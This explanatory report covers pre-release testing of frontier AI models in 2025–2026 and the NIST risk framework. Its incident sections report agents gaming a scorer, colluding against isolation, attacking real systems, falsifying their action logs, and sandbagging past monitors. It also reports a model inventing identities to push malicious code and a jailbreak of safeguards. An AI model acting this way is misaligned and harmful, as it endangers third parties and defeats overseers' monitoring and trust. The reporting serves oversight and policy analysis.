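On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to about 50 industry partners for defensive security work instead of selling it to the public, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. In the model's system card, Anthropic presents the limited release as its own decision and attributes it to the model's "large increase in capabilities".

UK AISI's results, including the first completed run of its 32-step simulated attack, are consistent with that decision but may not have prompted it, and the institute published them only after the announcement. UK AISI noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The tests therefore showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but did not show how well it would do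 against good defences.

The findings also went out of date quickly. The first version failed to finish a second simulated attack, on an industrial control network. About a month after the launch, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version completed that attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the original attack in 6 of 10, up from 3. Anyone who used the April result to decide how widely to share the May version would have underestimated its capabilities.

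Two White House offices asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners, citing security concerns. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had already been showing the model to officials for about a month. On 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

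CAISI then ran additional tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public two days later. The limited release had lasted 13 days. OpenAI said it would have preferred not to stagger the launch. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", but a White House official disputed the phrase, saying that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

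The official was formally right about Order 14409. In practice, though, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request and lifted the restriction after more government testing, which looks a lot like approval. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) mentions no finding that prompted the restriction or ended it. The government's emails about trusted partners begin the day before the limited launch, which suggests that GPT-5.6 was one of the first models to go through the new process.

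### A model withdrawn after three days

The outside finding that came closest to stopping a release involved two versions of one Anthropic model. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong cyber safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

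After learning of the Amazon report, the government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, barring foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 again (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

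Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the flaw was minor because all eight of the other models the company tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

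The company wanted its product back on sale, so its account deserves some caution. But if its comparison with other models is accurate, the government took the product away from every customer over something that older models could already do. The jailbreak may not have been the government's only concern, because Semafor reported that officials also worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China.

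The episode also showed that the Commerce Department could use export-control law to force a model off the market immediately, a power Order 14409 does not mention. Anthropic then promised that, for future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give government partners earlier access to both the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to work beside the testers. A finding made after launch has therefore changed the terms of pre-launch testing for future models.

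### Outside findings in the system cards of autumn 2026

In the system cards for the next round of models, outside testers mostly agreed with the developer. Anthropic wrote in its June card that METR's tests of Fable 5 were consistent with the company's view that the model remained well below Anthropic's engineers at AI research. It reported the same kind of agreement from METR in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Such agreement rarely changes a release, but it makes the company's rating more believable, particularly when it comes from an evaluator that has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning.

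The same card includes a rating that changed for another reason. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, but it still released the model.

Testers were less reassuring about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI found that Astra exceeded a task's limits in a minority of cases even when they were explicit, for example by carrying out simulated software supply-chain attacks. Apollo Research had mixed results, including a much lower rate of falsified data than with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade detection, Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without the monitors noticing, according to the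 system card.

OpenAI released Astra with a new precaution, monitoring every use of tools by the public version for signs of misaligned behaviour. In its safety overview, OpenAI says this takes significant computing power. This condition on the release is somewhere between a fix and a restriction, because the model keeps its faults and the company watches for them. It is unclear how much the outside findings contributed to the decision, since OpenAI's own evidence also supported it.

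### How far the public cases can be trusted

These cases are a small and biased sample. CAISI keeps most of its evaluations private. In the CAISI news that NIST had posted by June, the only pre-release results are from the 2024 tests of Sonnet and o1. The other published assessments of particular models are of Chinese ones, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The latest result on CAISI's NIST page is for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model whose weights were already public when CAISI assessed it.

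Developers wrote most of the other published accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both released their reports on the 2025 safeguard tests on 12 September, and each describes weaknesses that the company went on to fix. A company can safely describe a flaw once it is fixed, but describing an unfixed one would help attackers, and admitting that it ignored a tester's advice would embarrass it. Published cases therefore probably make developers seem to act on testers' findings more often than they do.

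They may also understate the number of delays. A company that postpones a launch after a bad result has no duty to tell anyone, and may never have announced a launch date. The lack of a recorded case is therefore weak evidence that no release has ever been stopped.

Even a well-described case rarely shows whether the outside test changed the release. Readers would need to know when the tester reported the problem, what the developer was planning then, and what it changed afterward. The Opus 4 case comes closest to showing this because Anthropic quoted Apollo's advice in full, but the company didn't say whether it had ever intended to release that snapshot. The GPT-5.6 release changed, but no finding has been published.

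The public cases show that outside testers can find serious problems that the developer's own staff missed, at least in safeguards. Examples are the two ChatGPT Agent flaws and the attack that made Anthropic restructure its filters. Only the companies and the testers know how often this happens.

### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026 several tests caused the kind of trouble they were meant to measure. In the largest, early that month, OpenAI set tens of thousands of its own agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of capture-the-flag tasks. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. Some tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's makers did not know. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

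Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored them, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. In about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined, agents had also made small falsifications in the record of their own actions, which testers rely on.

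These findings come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. Because there was so much text, they had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of free computing and could redact anything that wasn't public. They report no important redactions beyond those they mark. They stand by their conclusions, but say the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions while drafting. It is to their credit that they disclosed this pressure, which any evaluator that depends on invitations will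 feel.

Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and had added a fourth by 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no sign that the models tried to conceal their actions in the four cases, unlike in OpenAI's incidents.

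UK AISI, an outside tester, also had trouble when it compared two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. Mythos 5 took unapproved actions against real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records no real-world harm, but notes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

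The rates (about one run in five for Mythos 5 and one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol) are not a fair comparison of the two models. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. It also left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

UK AISI regards the episode as an example of what it exists to uncover, found in a controlled evaluation. "Controlled" overstates it, because the activity began on 25 July and the institute noticed only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. It then stopped every run within an hour, told GitHub (the code-hosting site involved) and the people affected, and published its own mistakes. The main one was that it had decided to allow internet access when models were weaker and had not reconsidered soon enough.

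Both OpenAI's and UK AISI's agents had tasks that were impossible or seemed to be. In some of the UK runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules. This suggests that testers could prevent some bad behaviour just by checking that each task has a solution. Other UK agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so this check wouldn't prevent all of it.

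The incidents led Anthropic to pause some external cyber evaluations and tighten its containment and monitoring, Ticong reports. A few weeks later, the company withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. A connection is plausible, but neither Anthropic nor UK AISI has confirmed one. Anthropic also seems to have reduced the harmful behaviour itself. In its simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that these figures don't predict the model's real-world behaviour.

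### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026 CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or evaluating AI agents. They are for any organisation that runs agents on long tasks with little supervision, whether a developer or an outside tester. CAISI drew on its own experience of testing models securely and on existing federal guidance for cybersecurity incidents, according to ExecutiveGov.

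The document defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee them. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident (National Law Review, 2026). The practices fall into five stages, and most of them respond to something that went wrong or right in July.

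| Stage | What the practices ask for | Parallel in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare (2 practices) | Give agents as little access as possible, allow connections only to approved sites, and expect agents to find misconfigurations | UK AISI's open internet access; Anthropic's accidental connection |
| Detect (2) | Monitor reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and keep the logs out of the agents' reach | Three days before UK AISI noticed; falsified transcripts at OpenAI |
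| Respond (2) | Preserve evidence, stop the affected agents and pause similar ones | UK AISI's shutdown within an hour |
| Recover (1) | Rebuild from clean versions and check that new controls would have caught the incident | Anthropic's pause in some outside evaluations |
| Report (3) | Tell affected parties and the government, and the public where required | UK AISI's notice to GitHub and its public report |

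The document uses "uninstructed" narrowly. If an agent follows hidden instructions planted by an attacker, its action counts as instructed, and the event is an ordinary attack. July's incidents were a harder case because some UK agents followed directions left by another agent, and OpenAI's agents handed tasks to one another. Both events would count as control incidents, since the first agent in each chain clearly acted without instruction. But a company that wanted to report fewer control incidents could dispute how to classify the agents that joined later.

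One practice for incidents during training is to avoid recovery methods that reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. This is sound, because penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to avoid the monitor. However, nobody has a reliable way to check whether a repair has fixed the behaviour or hidden it.

Tighter controls also make tests less realistic. UK AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and a model confined to a few approved sites may look weaker than it is. The institute's answer is to build finer network controls into its simulated networks and justify each grant of internet access. This should keep much of the realism if testers do it carefully.

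The ten practices are not binding. An organisation's own leadership decides whether the risk of a run is acceptable, and after making any legally required reports, the organisation can choose whether to share details of control incidents with CAISI and the NSA. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review still expect the practices to become the standard for whether an AI developer behaved reasonably, through contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

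## What does the NIST framework ask for on testing before release?

Like the October 2026 practices, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance from the US government, but it is older and much broader. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, less than two months before GPT-4 came out. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the framework is for organisations of any size in any sector, so the same text covers a bank that buys loan-scoring software and a company that trains a frontier model. Its general rule is that "AI systems should be tested before their deployment and regularly while in operation." NIST leaves most of the rest to each organisation, including who does the testing and what result is good enough.

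### The four functions, and one chatbot

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes 72 things a well-run organisation should have in place. It calls these subcategories and groups them into four functions. Under "govern", the organisation sets its policies and decides who is responsible for what. Under "map", it works out what a particular system is for, whom it might affect and what could go wrong. "Measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers decisions about the risks found in testing. An organisation can pick the subcategories that suit it and work in any order, though NIST expects most to set up governance first and then start mapping.

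Suppose a hospital group licenses a language model from a developer and builds a chatbot on it to answer patients' questions about appointments and medicines.

The work under Govern starts before there is a chatbot to test. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about risk, so the group's leadership is accountable for the release, whatever the software team recommends. The hospital also plans how to shut a system down safely (Govern 1.7) and what to do if the licensed model fails (Govern 6.2).

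Next, staff map the chatbot's use by writing down who will use it (including worried parents at night), the limits of the model's knowledge (Map 2.2) and how employees will oversee it (Map 3.5). They also set a risk tolerance (Map 1.5), such as at most one dangerous answer in every 1,000 about medicine. The hospital should now know enough for a first "go/no-go" decision, and it could stop here if adding staff to the phone line would serve patients better.

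If the hospital goes ahead, it follows Measure 1.1 by starting with the most significant risks, beginning with wrong doses, and recording any that it can't measure. Because Measure 2.3 calls for conditions similar to real use, the hospital tests the chatbot on 1,000 questions from its phone logs instead of a textbook. Pharmacists who didn't work on the chatbot mark the answers and find four dangerous ones, all about children's doses. Even if they had found none, the test would have been too small to support a limit of one dangerous answer in 1,000, which would take about 3,000 answers with no dangerous ones.

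Four dangerous answers in 1,000 is well over the limit, so the hospital has to manage the risk. Manage 1.3 lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it as options. The hospital could mitigate the risk by sending every question about a child to a pharmacist and testing again, or avoid it by dropping medicine questions. It drops them, releases a chatbot that handles only appointments, documents the remaining risks for users (Manage 1.4) and keeps monitoring.

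A sensible hospital would probably do much of this without a framework, but following one leaves a written record of the limit, the test and the decision, which an outsider could check later.

### What NIST says about outsiders

Three subcategories determine how much part outsiders have in this process, and all three are weaker than they first appear.

Under Govern 5.1, an organisation should gather feedback about a system's possible effects "from those external to the team" behind it, decide which points matter most and act on them. These people can work for the same organisation, so the hospital's own pharmacists would count. Under Govern 5.2, the team should also regularly work this feedback into the system after someone has judged its merits.

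Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments should involve in-house experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors", so a developer can meet this part using only its own staff. Organisations should also consult users, outside specialists and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". This condition is odd because a company willing to accept more risk needs to consult fewer people, including those who would bear the risk.

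Manage 1.1 covers the release decision, in which someone determines whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". The subcategory doesn't specify who decides or what evidence they need. Outside testers can inform the decision but don't take part in making it.

NIST notes in the same text that independent review can make testing more effective and reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. But a developer that gave METR employee-like access and one that tested everything in-house could both truthfully say they followed the framework.

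### The Generative AI Profile

A profile adapts the AI RMF to a particular setting or technology. On 26 July 2024, NIST released the profile for generative AI, which Executive Order 14110 had required as a companion to the framework. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests more than 200 actions for dealing with them.

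| Risk | What it covers | Possible grouping |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence | Malfunction |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime | Malfunction |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, and inferences about people | All three |
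| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions from training and running models | Societal |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse performance for some groups, stereotypes, overly uniform output | Malfunction |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, emotional attachment or needless distrust | Misuse |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content at scale | Misuse |
| Information security | Help with cyberattacks, and attacks on the AI system itself | Misuse |
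| Intellectual property | Copying protected works, exposing trade secrets | Societal |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults without consent | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Badly vetted or untraceable data, models and software from suppliers | Malfunction |

The last column follows one possible grouping that NIST gives in a footnote. The grouping isn't a perfect fit, since a patient who trusts a chatbot too much isn't really misusing it.

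NIST limited the list to risks for which there was evidence in mid-2024 and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. That was reasonable at the time, but the list is now out of date. It has no entry for a model that hides its abilities during a test or takes harmful actions that nobody asked for, as agents did in July 2026. The University of California, Berkeley has its own profile for developers of large general-purpose models, first published in 2023. An update six months after NIST's profile came out, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), added material on deliberate underperformance in tests, deception and models' awareness of their own situation.

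Several of NIST's suggested actions bear directly on testing before release, besides those on harmful bias and on filtering harmful output. Organisations should:

- set policies for testing risky capabilities and safeguards before deployment and afterwards, "through internal and external evaluations";
- match the type and strength of independent evaluations to the risks they have identified;
- involve national-security professionals if a system may raise national-security risks;
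- share test results with the people who have authority to approve a release;
- check that the people running feedback exercises did not help to develop the same model;
- document how the results of those exercises affected the go/no-go decision;
- prepare a plan to halt development or deployment if a system poses an unacceptable risk.

NIST asks organisations to document how exercises affected the decision, but not to publish that record. The record would be especially useful if companies kept it and published it, because in the public cases from 2023 to 2026 outsiders can rarely tell whether a test changed a release.

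For Govern 5.1, the profile suggests only setting aside time and resources for outreach and feedback and, before any interactive session, documenting how the system interacts with users. It adds nothing for Manage 1.1, which covers the release decision, because NIST suggested actions for only some subcategories. The gap is awkward because pre-deployment testing is meant to inform that decision. Barrett and colleagues make the decision their first priority, and advise developers to check or update each high-priority step in the Barrett profile, including red-teaming and risk thresholds, whenever they decide whether to proceed with a major stage of development or deployment.

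### Why present tests fall short

NIST warns in an appendix to the profile that current pre-deployment testing methods may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to the settings in which people will use a system.

A test may measure the wrong thing. Developers have demonstrated models by having them play video games or take exams designed for people, such as professional licensing tests, but a good score doesn't guarantee that the model is reliable in that field. The hospital's chatbot might pass a pharmacist's licensing exam and still mishandle a misspelled question from a parent who leaves out the child's weight. Similarly, jailbreak tests show whether someone can get around the safeguards but may reveal little about how accurate the ordinary answers are.

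Laboratory conditions also differ from real ones. Small changes in prompt wording can alter a model's output, and the public will use the model in more ways than any benchmark includes. Slow effects on society, such as changes in politics or jobs, are even harder to estimate in advance. NIST adds that reference data can contain wrong labels, so a model may be marked wrong for a correct answer.

NIST suggests that organisations avoid drawing broad conclusions from anecdotes and check whether each measure captures the concept it is supposed to. For a concept such as hateful content, this means involving people who understand the subject. The advice is sound, but NIST gives no guidance on whether a company should delay a release if it finds its tests inadequate. NIST treats current "pre-deployment testing" practices as a stopgap that organisations may use until better methods mature.

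### Three kinds of public feedback

NIST suggests checking conventional tests against what it calls structured public feedback, which takes three forms.

Participatory engagement means asking people what they think through focus groups, small user studies or surveys. It is the least structured form and usually happens early, when a product is still easy to change. The hospital could show patients a rough version of the chatbot and learn that many expect it to know their medical history.

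In field testing, people use the system under conditions like those after release. Organisations observe how people interpret the output and what they do next, sometimes in randomised experiments. With enough users, they can estimate how often a harm would occur. The hospital might give the chatbot to 2,000 volunteers for a month and count how many followed a wrong answer. That count is much closer to what the decision-makers need to know than the pharmacists' marks, but the test takes longer and exposes the volunteers to some risk.

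Red-teaming is the last of the three forms, and NIST lists four kinds of red team:

| Red team | Who does the work | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Ordinary users, who draw on their own experience | With large groups |
| Expert | Specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity | When judging an answer takes expertise |
| Combination | Both; for example, experts check or rewrite the public's prompts | When there are too few specialists |
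| Human and AI | People working with a generative model | When cost matters, or to find different harms |

The 2023 DEF CON exercise used the general public, while OpenAI recruited a team of experts for GPT-4. Calling an expert team's work "public feedback" stretches the term, because a company can hire five chemists under confidentiality agreements and count their work in that category. The category is therefore a poor guide to how much say the public has had.

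Who is on a red team affects what it finds. NIST recommends teams that are diverse in demographics and disciplines and that understand the culture in which people will use the system. It also recommends analysing a red team's results further before acting on them. It says participants should give informed consent and be compensated. Four months after NIST published this guidance, artists who had been testing Sora leaked access to it, complaining that their work was unpaid.

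### The exercise that NIST did not publish

In October 2024, NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence had red-teamers in Arlington test both the profile and the AI systems. The exercise grew out of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme NIST launched in May 2024 to study how AI systems affect people in realistic settings.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a short paper the organisers wrote a year later, describes the set-up. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter an online qualifying round, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in everyday roles, trying to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers.

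The team for the in-person round came from the 30 highest scorers. News reports put attendance at about 40, so other people probably joined them. The team split into two groups and attacked office software from four companies that had applied to take part. For each of six risk categories, they tried to make the software misbehave and then judged whether the category was useful for guiding red-teaming.

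The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes some of the 139 new attacks the team found, drawing on Wired's reporting. Meta's Llama model shared information about joining terrorist groups when the testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. A red team that tested only in English would have missed the Llama result, which supports NIST's advice on who should take part.

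The testers found some of the profile's categories too vague. Kennedy and colleagues say this is a common criticism of such lists, because what counts as harmful depends on local norms and the setting. Their paper describes the design of the exercise but leaves the findings to a conference talk. It calls the government partner for the Arlington event "undisclosed".

According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter told Wired that officials held back the finished report to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that hostility to the exercise's links with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) played a part. Another theory is that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

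These accounts are anonymous and don't fully agree, so the motive remains uncertain. If the first is right, the new administration may not have had to suppress anything, because officials guessed what it would want. A former NIST employee told Wired that publishing such work had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. Singapore's government, by contrast, has followed up on a similar exercise that it ran with Humane Intelligence across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues report that the exercise produced data for new benchmarks, which Singapore is pursuing.

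### What NIST left out

NIST sets no failure rate or capability level that should stop a release. The profile suggests that organisations "establish minimum thresholds" and review them when approving a deployment, but each organisation picks its own. A second hospital that tolerated one dangerous medicine answer in 100 could run the same test, get the same four errors in 1,000 and release the full chatbot, and it would have followed the framework just as closely as the first.

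The AI RMF comes closest to a hard limit in a line quoted by Barrett and colleagues. If a system presents unacceptable risks, such as imminent significant harm or catastrophic risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them. But the organisation itself judges which risks are unacceptable.

NIST had good reasons for not setting numerical limits. No single limit could suit both a film guide and a model that can write malware, and NIST regards the science of AI measurement as immature. A precise threshold isn't much use if the test used to apply it is unreliable. But these reasons don't explain why NIST didn't suggest that organisations publish their own thresholds, as the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to do. Publishing them would take little effort and would let outsiders compare the two hospitals.

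The NIST framework is voluntary, so an organisation can adopt some parts and skip others. The framework has no certification or inspection scheme.

Neither document gives CAISI or any other body a role in a release, and neither sets a minimum for testing time or access to the model. A developer could invite an outside evaluator for two days, with safeguards on and no view of the model's reasoning, and still report an external evaluation.

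The framework therefore works better as a list of questions than as a standard. An outsider can ask a developer who made the release decision, what limit applied and who was consulted, and the developer can't easily dismiss these questions as strange. Barrett and colleagues go further and treat certain steps, including thresholds and red-teaming, as minimum expectations. But their profile is university guidance, so developers are as free to ignore it as they are to ignore the NIST framework.

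### The revision

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise its *AI Risk Management Framework* and remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change. By late 2026 NIST had not published the revision, and the framework's web page still offered version 1.0 with a note that it "is being revised".

If NIST follows the instruction literally, it will not change much of the core. None of the 72 subcategories mentions misinformation or climate change, although Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact. The instruction applies most clearly to Govern 3, a category about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Under one of its two subcategories, a diverse team should inform decisions about risk, including diversity of discipline and experience. The other is about who oversees AI systems and has little to do with DEI, so NIST would probably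 keep it under a new heading.

If the instruction covers the Generative AI Profile, more of that document could be cut. Misinformation is a main subject of its information-integrity risk, and many of its suggested actions are labeled with that risk. Its environmental risk deals with energy use and carbon emissions, so an instruction about "climate change" might not affect it.

Companies could still test for these problems if the words were removed, and some will because their customers care. But a company that wants to drop such a test could cite the revised framework as its reason. Part of the reason to use varied red teams is that they help find flaws, as the Llama result in Marathi and Gujarati showed, so an editor who treats every mention of diversity as political could also remove useful testing advice.

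Meanwhile, organisations are relying on version 1.0, from January 2023. The delay may be doing more harm than the deletions would, because NIST wrote that version before GPT-4 came out and before companies ran AI agents for days with little supervision.

### NIST's evaluation work in 2026

While the revision is pending, NIST has been writing more detailed guidance on how to test. Within the agency, CAISI concentrates on frontier models and national security, and the Information Technology Laboratory, which leads the AI RMF, writes for all kinds of organisations.

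NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from CAISI, covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents. It was open for comment until 31 March 2026 and acknowledges that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents research on how reliable AI agents are. Reliability matters for the release decision because an agent that succeeds on average may still fail unpredictably.

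The laboratory's main proposal is the TEVV-Athlon, which it announced on 7 August 2026. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, NIST's umbrella term for checking that a system works and does what its users need. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the proposal as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. According to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an organisation starts from its own objectives and follows a four-stage method to design an assessment. The assessment's "events" and "tools" produce data on "blocks" related to what the organisation wants to measure.

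For the hospital, an event might be a session in which volunteers question the chatbot, and a tool might be a program that checks the chatbot's answers against a list of safe doses. Both could supply data about accuracy. If their results conflicted, the hospital would learn that one of its measures was wrong, which it could not learn from a single benchmark score.

The TEVV-Athlon deals with the mismatch between laboratory tests and real use that NIST described in 2024. But organisations still choose their own objectives, so a company can design an assessment that leaves out a risk it doesn't want to know about. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026.

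Other projects are narrower. On 27 July NIST unveiled its AI Technology Evaluation platform, which grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The same month it published draft templates for the documents companies publish about their AI systems, which could make test results easier to compare if developers adopt them. In April it released a concept note for an AI RMF profile for operators of critical infrastructure. A hospital or power company might find such a profile more useful than the general framework, because NIST can be more specific about acceptable failures when it knows what the system controls.

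## How do frameworks deal with bias that comes from training data?

Language models learn from human writing, and image generators learn from pictures and their captions. Both pick up patterns in that material, including unfair ones. NIST's guidance, European law and American procurement rules are all meant to limit the resulting harm, but they are based on different ideas of what an unbiased model would be.

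### How data produces bias

People who write little online, or whose language has few digital texts, contribute little to the training data, so a model usually serves them worse. NIST warns that language models may perform worse in languages other than English and in some dialects. The harm grows when an organisation assumes that the model works equally well for everyone. If the hospital group in the earlier example replaced its interpreters with a chatbot that often misreads Vietnamese, its Vietnamese-speaking patients would be worse off than before.

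Data also records past decisions. If a company trains a hiring model on ten years of its own records, and its managers mostly turned women down for engineering jobs in those years, the model will learn to do the same. Deleting each applicant's sex from the records doesn't fix this, because other details reveal it, such as a women's football club on a CV. NIST calls such details proxies and gives dialect and image metadata as examples. NIST also reported in 2024 that image generators underrepresented women, racial minorities and people with disabilities when prompted for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges. The generators had difficulty breaking a stereotype even when prompted to.

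Much training data is labelled with people's judgements, such as whether a comment is abusive or which of two answers is better. The model learns these opinions as if they were facts. If all the labellers live in one country, the model could still learn that country's idea of politeness even when the text comes from forty countries. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, in a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, therefore includes labels in the data that should be relevant and representative.

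Finally, a model may learn from text that another model wrote. NIST warns that relying too much on such synthetic data can cause "model collapse", in which the new model's output loses some of the original variety. In a simplified example, an expression occurs once in every 1,000 sentences, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them contains the expression is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, and in that case a second model trained only on those sentences can't learn it. Real training sets are vastly larger, so the loss begins with much rarer material, which can include the usage of small groups and the last texts in an endangered language.

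Model collapse is one cause of what NIST calls homogenization, meaning output that is too uniform. NIST puts homogenization in the same risk category as harmful bias because each makes the other worse. The problem grows when many products run on the same few models. If ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they all use one model that gives all of them the same result, the chance is 20%. Barrett and colleagues list "correlated bias and discrimination" among the factors that can make a model's harms significant, severe or catastrophic.

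### NIST's three sources, and the problem of a baseline

In 2022 NIST sorted the sources of bias into three categories, as quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022). Statistical and computational bias arises when a sample doesn't represent the population, often because an algorithm learned from one type of data and can't extrapolate beyond it. Systemic bias comes from institutional procedures that favour some social groups and disadvantage others. Human bias is the systematic error people make in their thinking when they rely on a few rules of thumb.

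The hiring model could suffer from all three kinds of bias. Few women applied, so the sample is small. The company's practices disadvantaged those who did, so the records would be unfair even if there were more of them. A recruiter who treats a score of 71 as clearly better than 69 then adds her own error to the model's output. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* says that each kind can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate.

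Most remedies deal only with the first kind. NIST's 2022 report criticized attempts to fix bias for concentrating on representative data sets and fair algorithms while overlooking human and institutional causes. The criticism is fair, because a model trained on a complete record of unfair decisions still learns the unfair pattern, and more of the same data only helps it learn that pattern more precisely. Even a model whose harmful biases are under control may not be fair. NIST's example is a system whose predictions are somewhat balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities can't use.

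Deciding whether a gap between groups is harmful also requires a baseline for comparison. The Generative AI Profile acknowledges in a footnote that the right baseline can be hard to establish, so people may disagree about when a disparity is a harm. NIST avoids this disagreement by choosing examples, such as the Vietnamese-speaking patients, in which someone ends up worse off than with no AI system at all.

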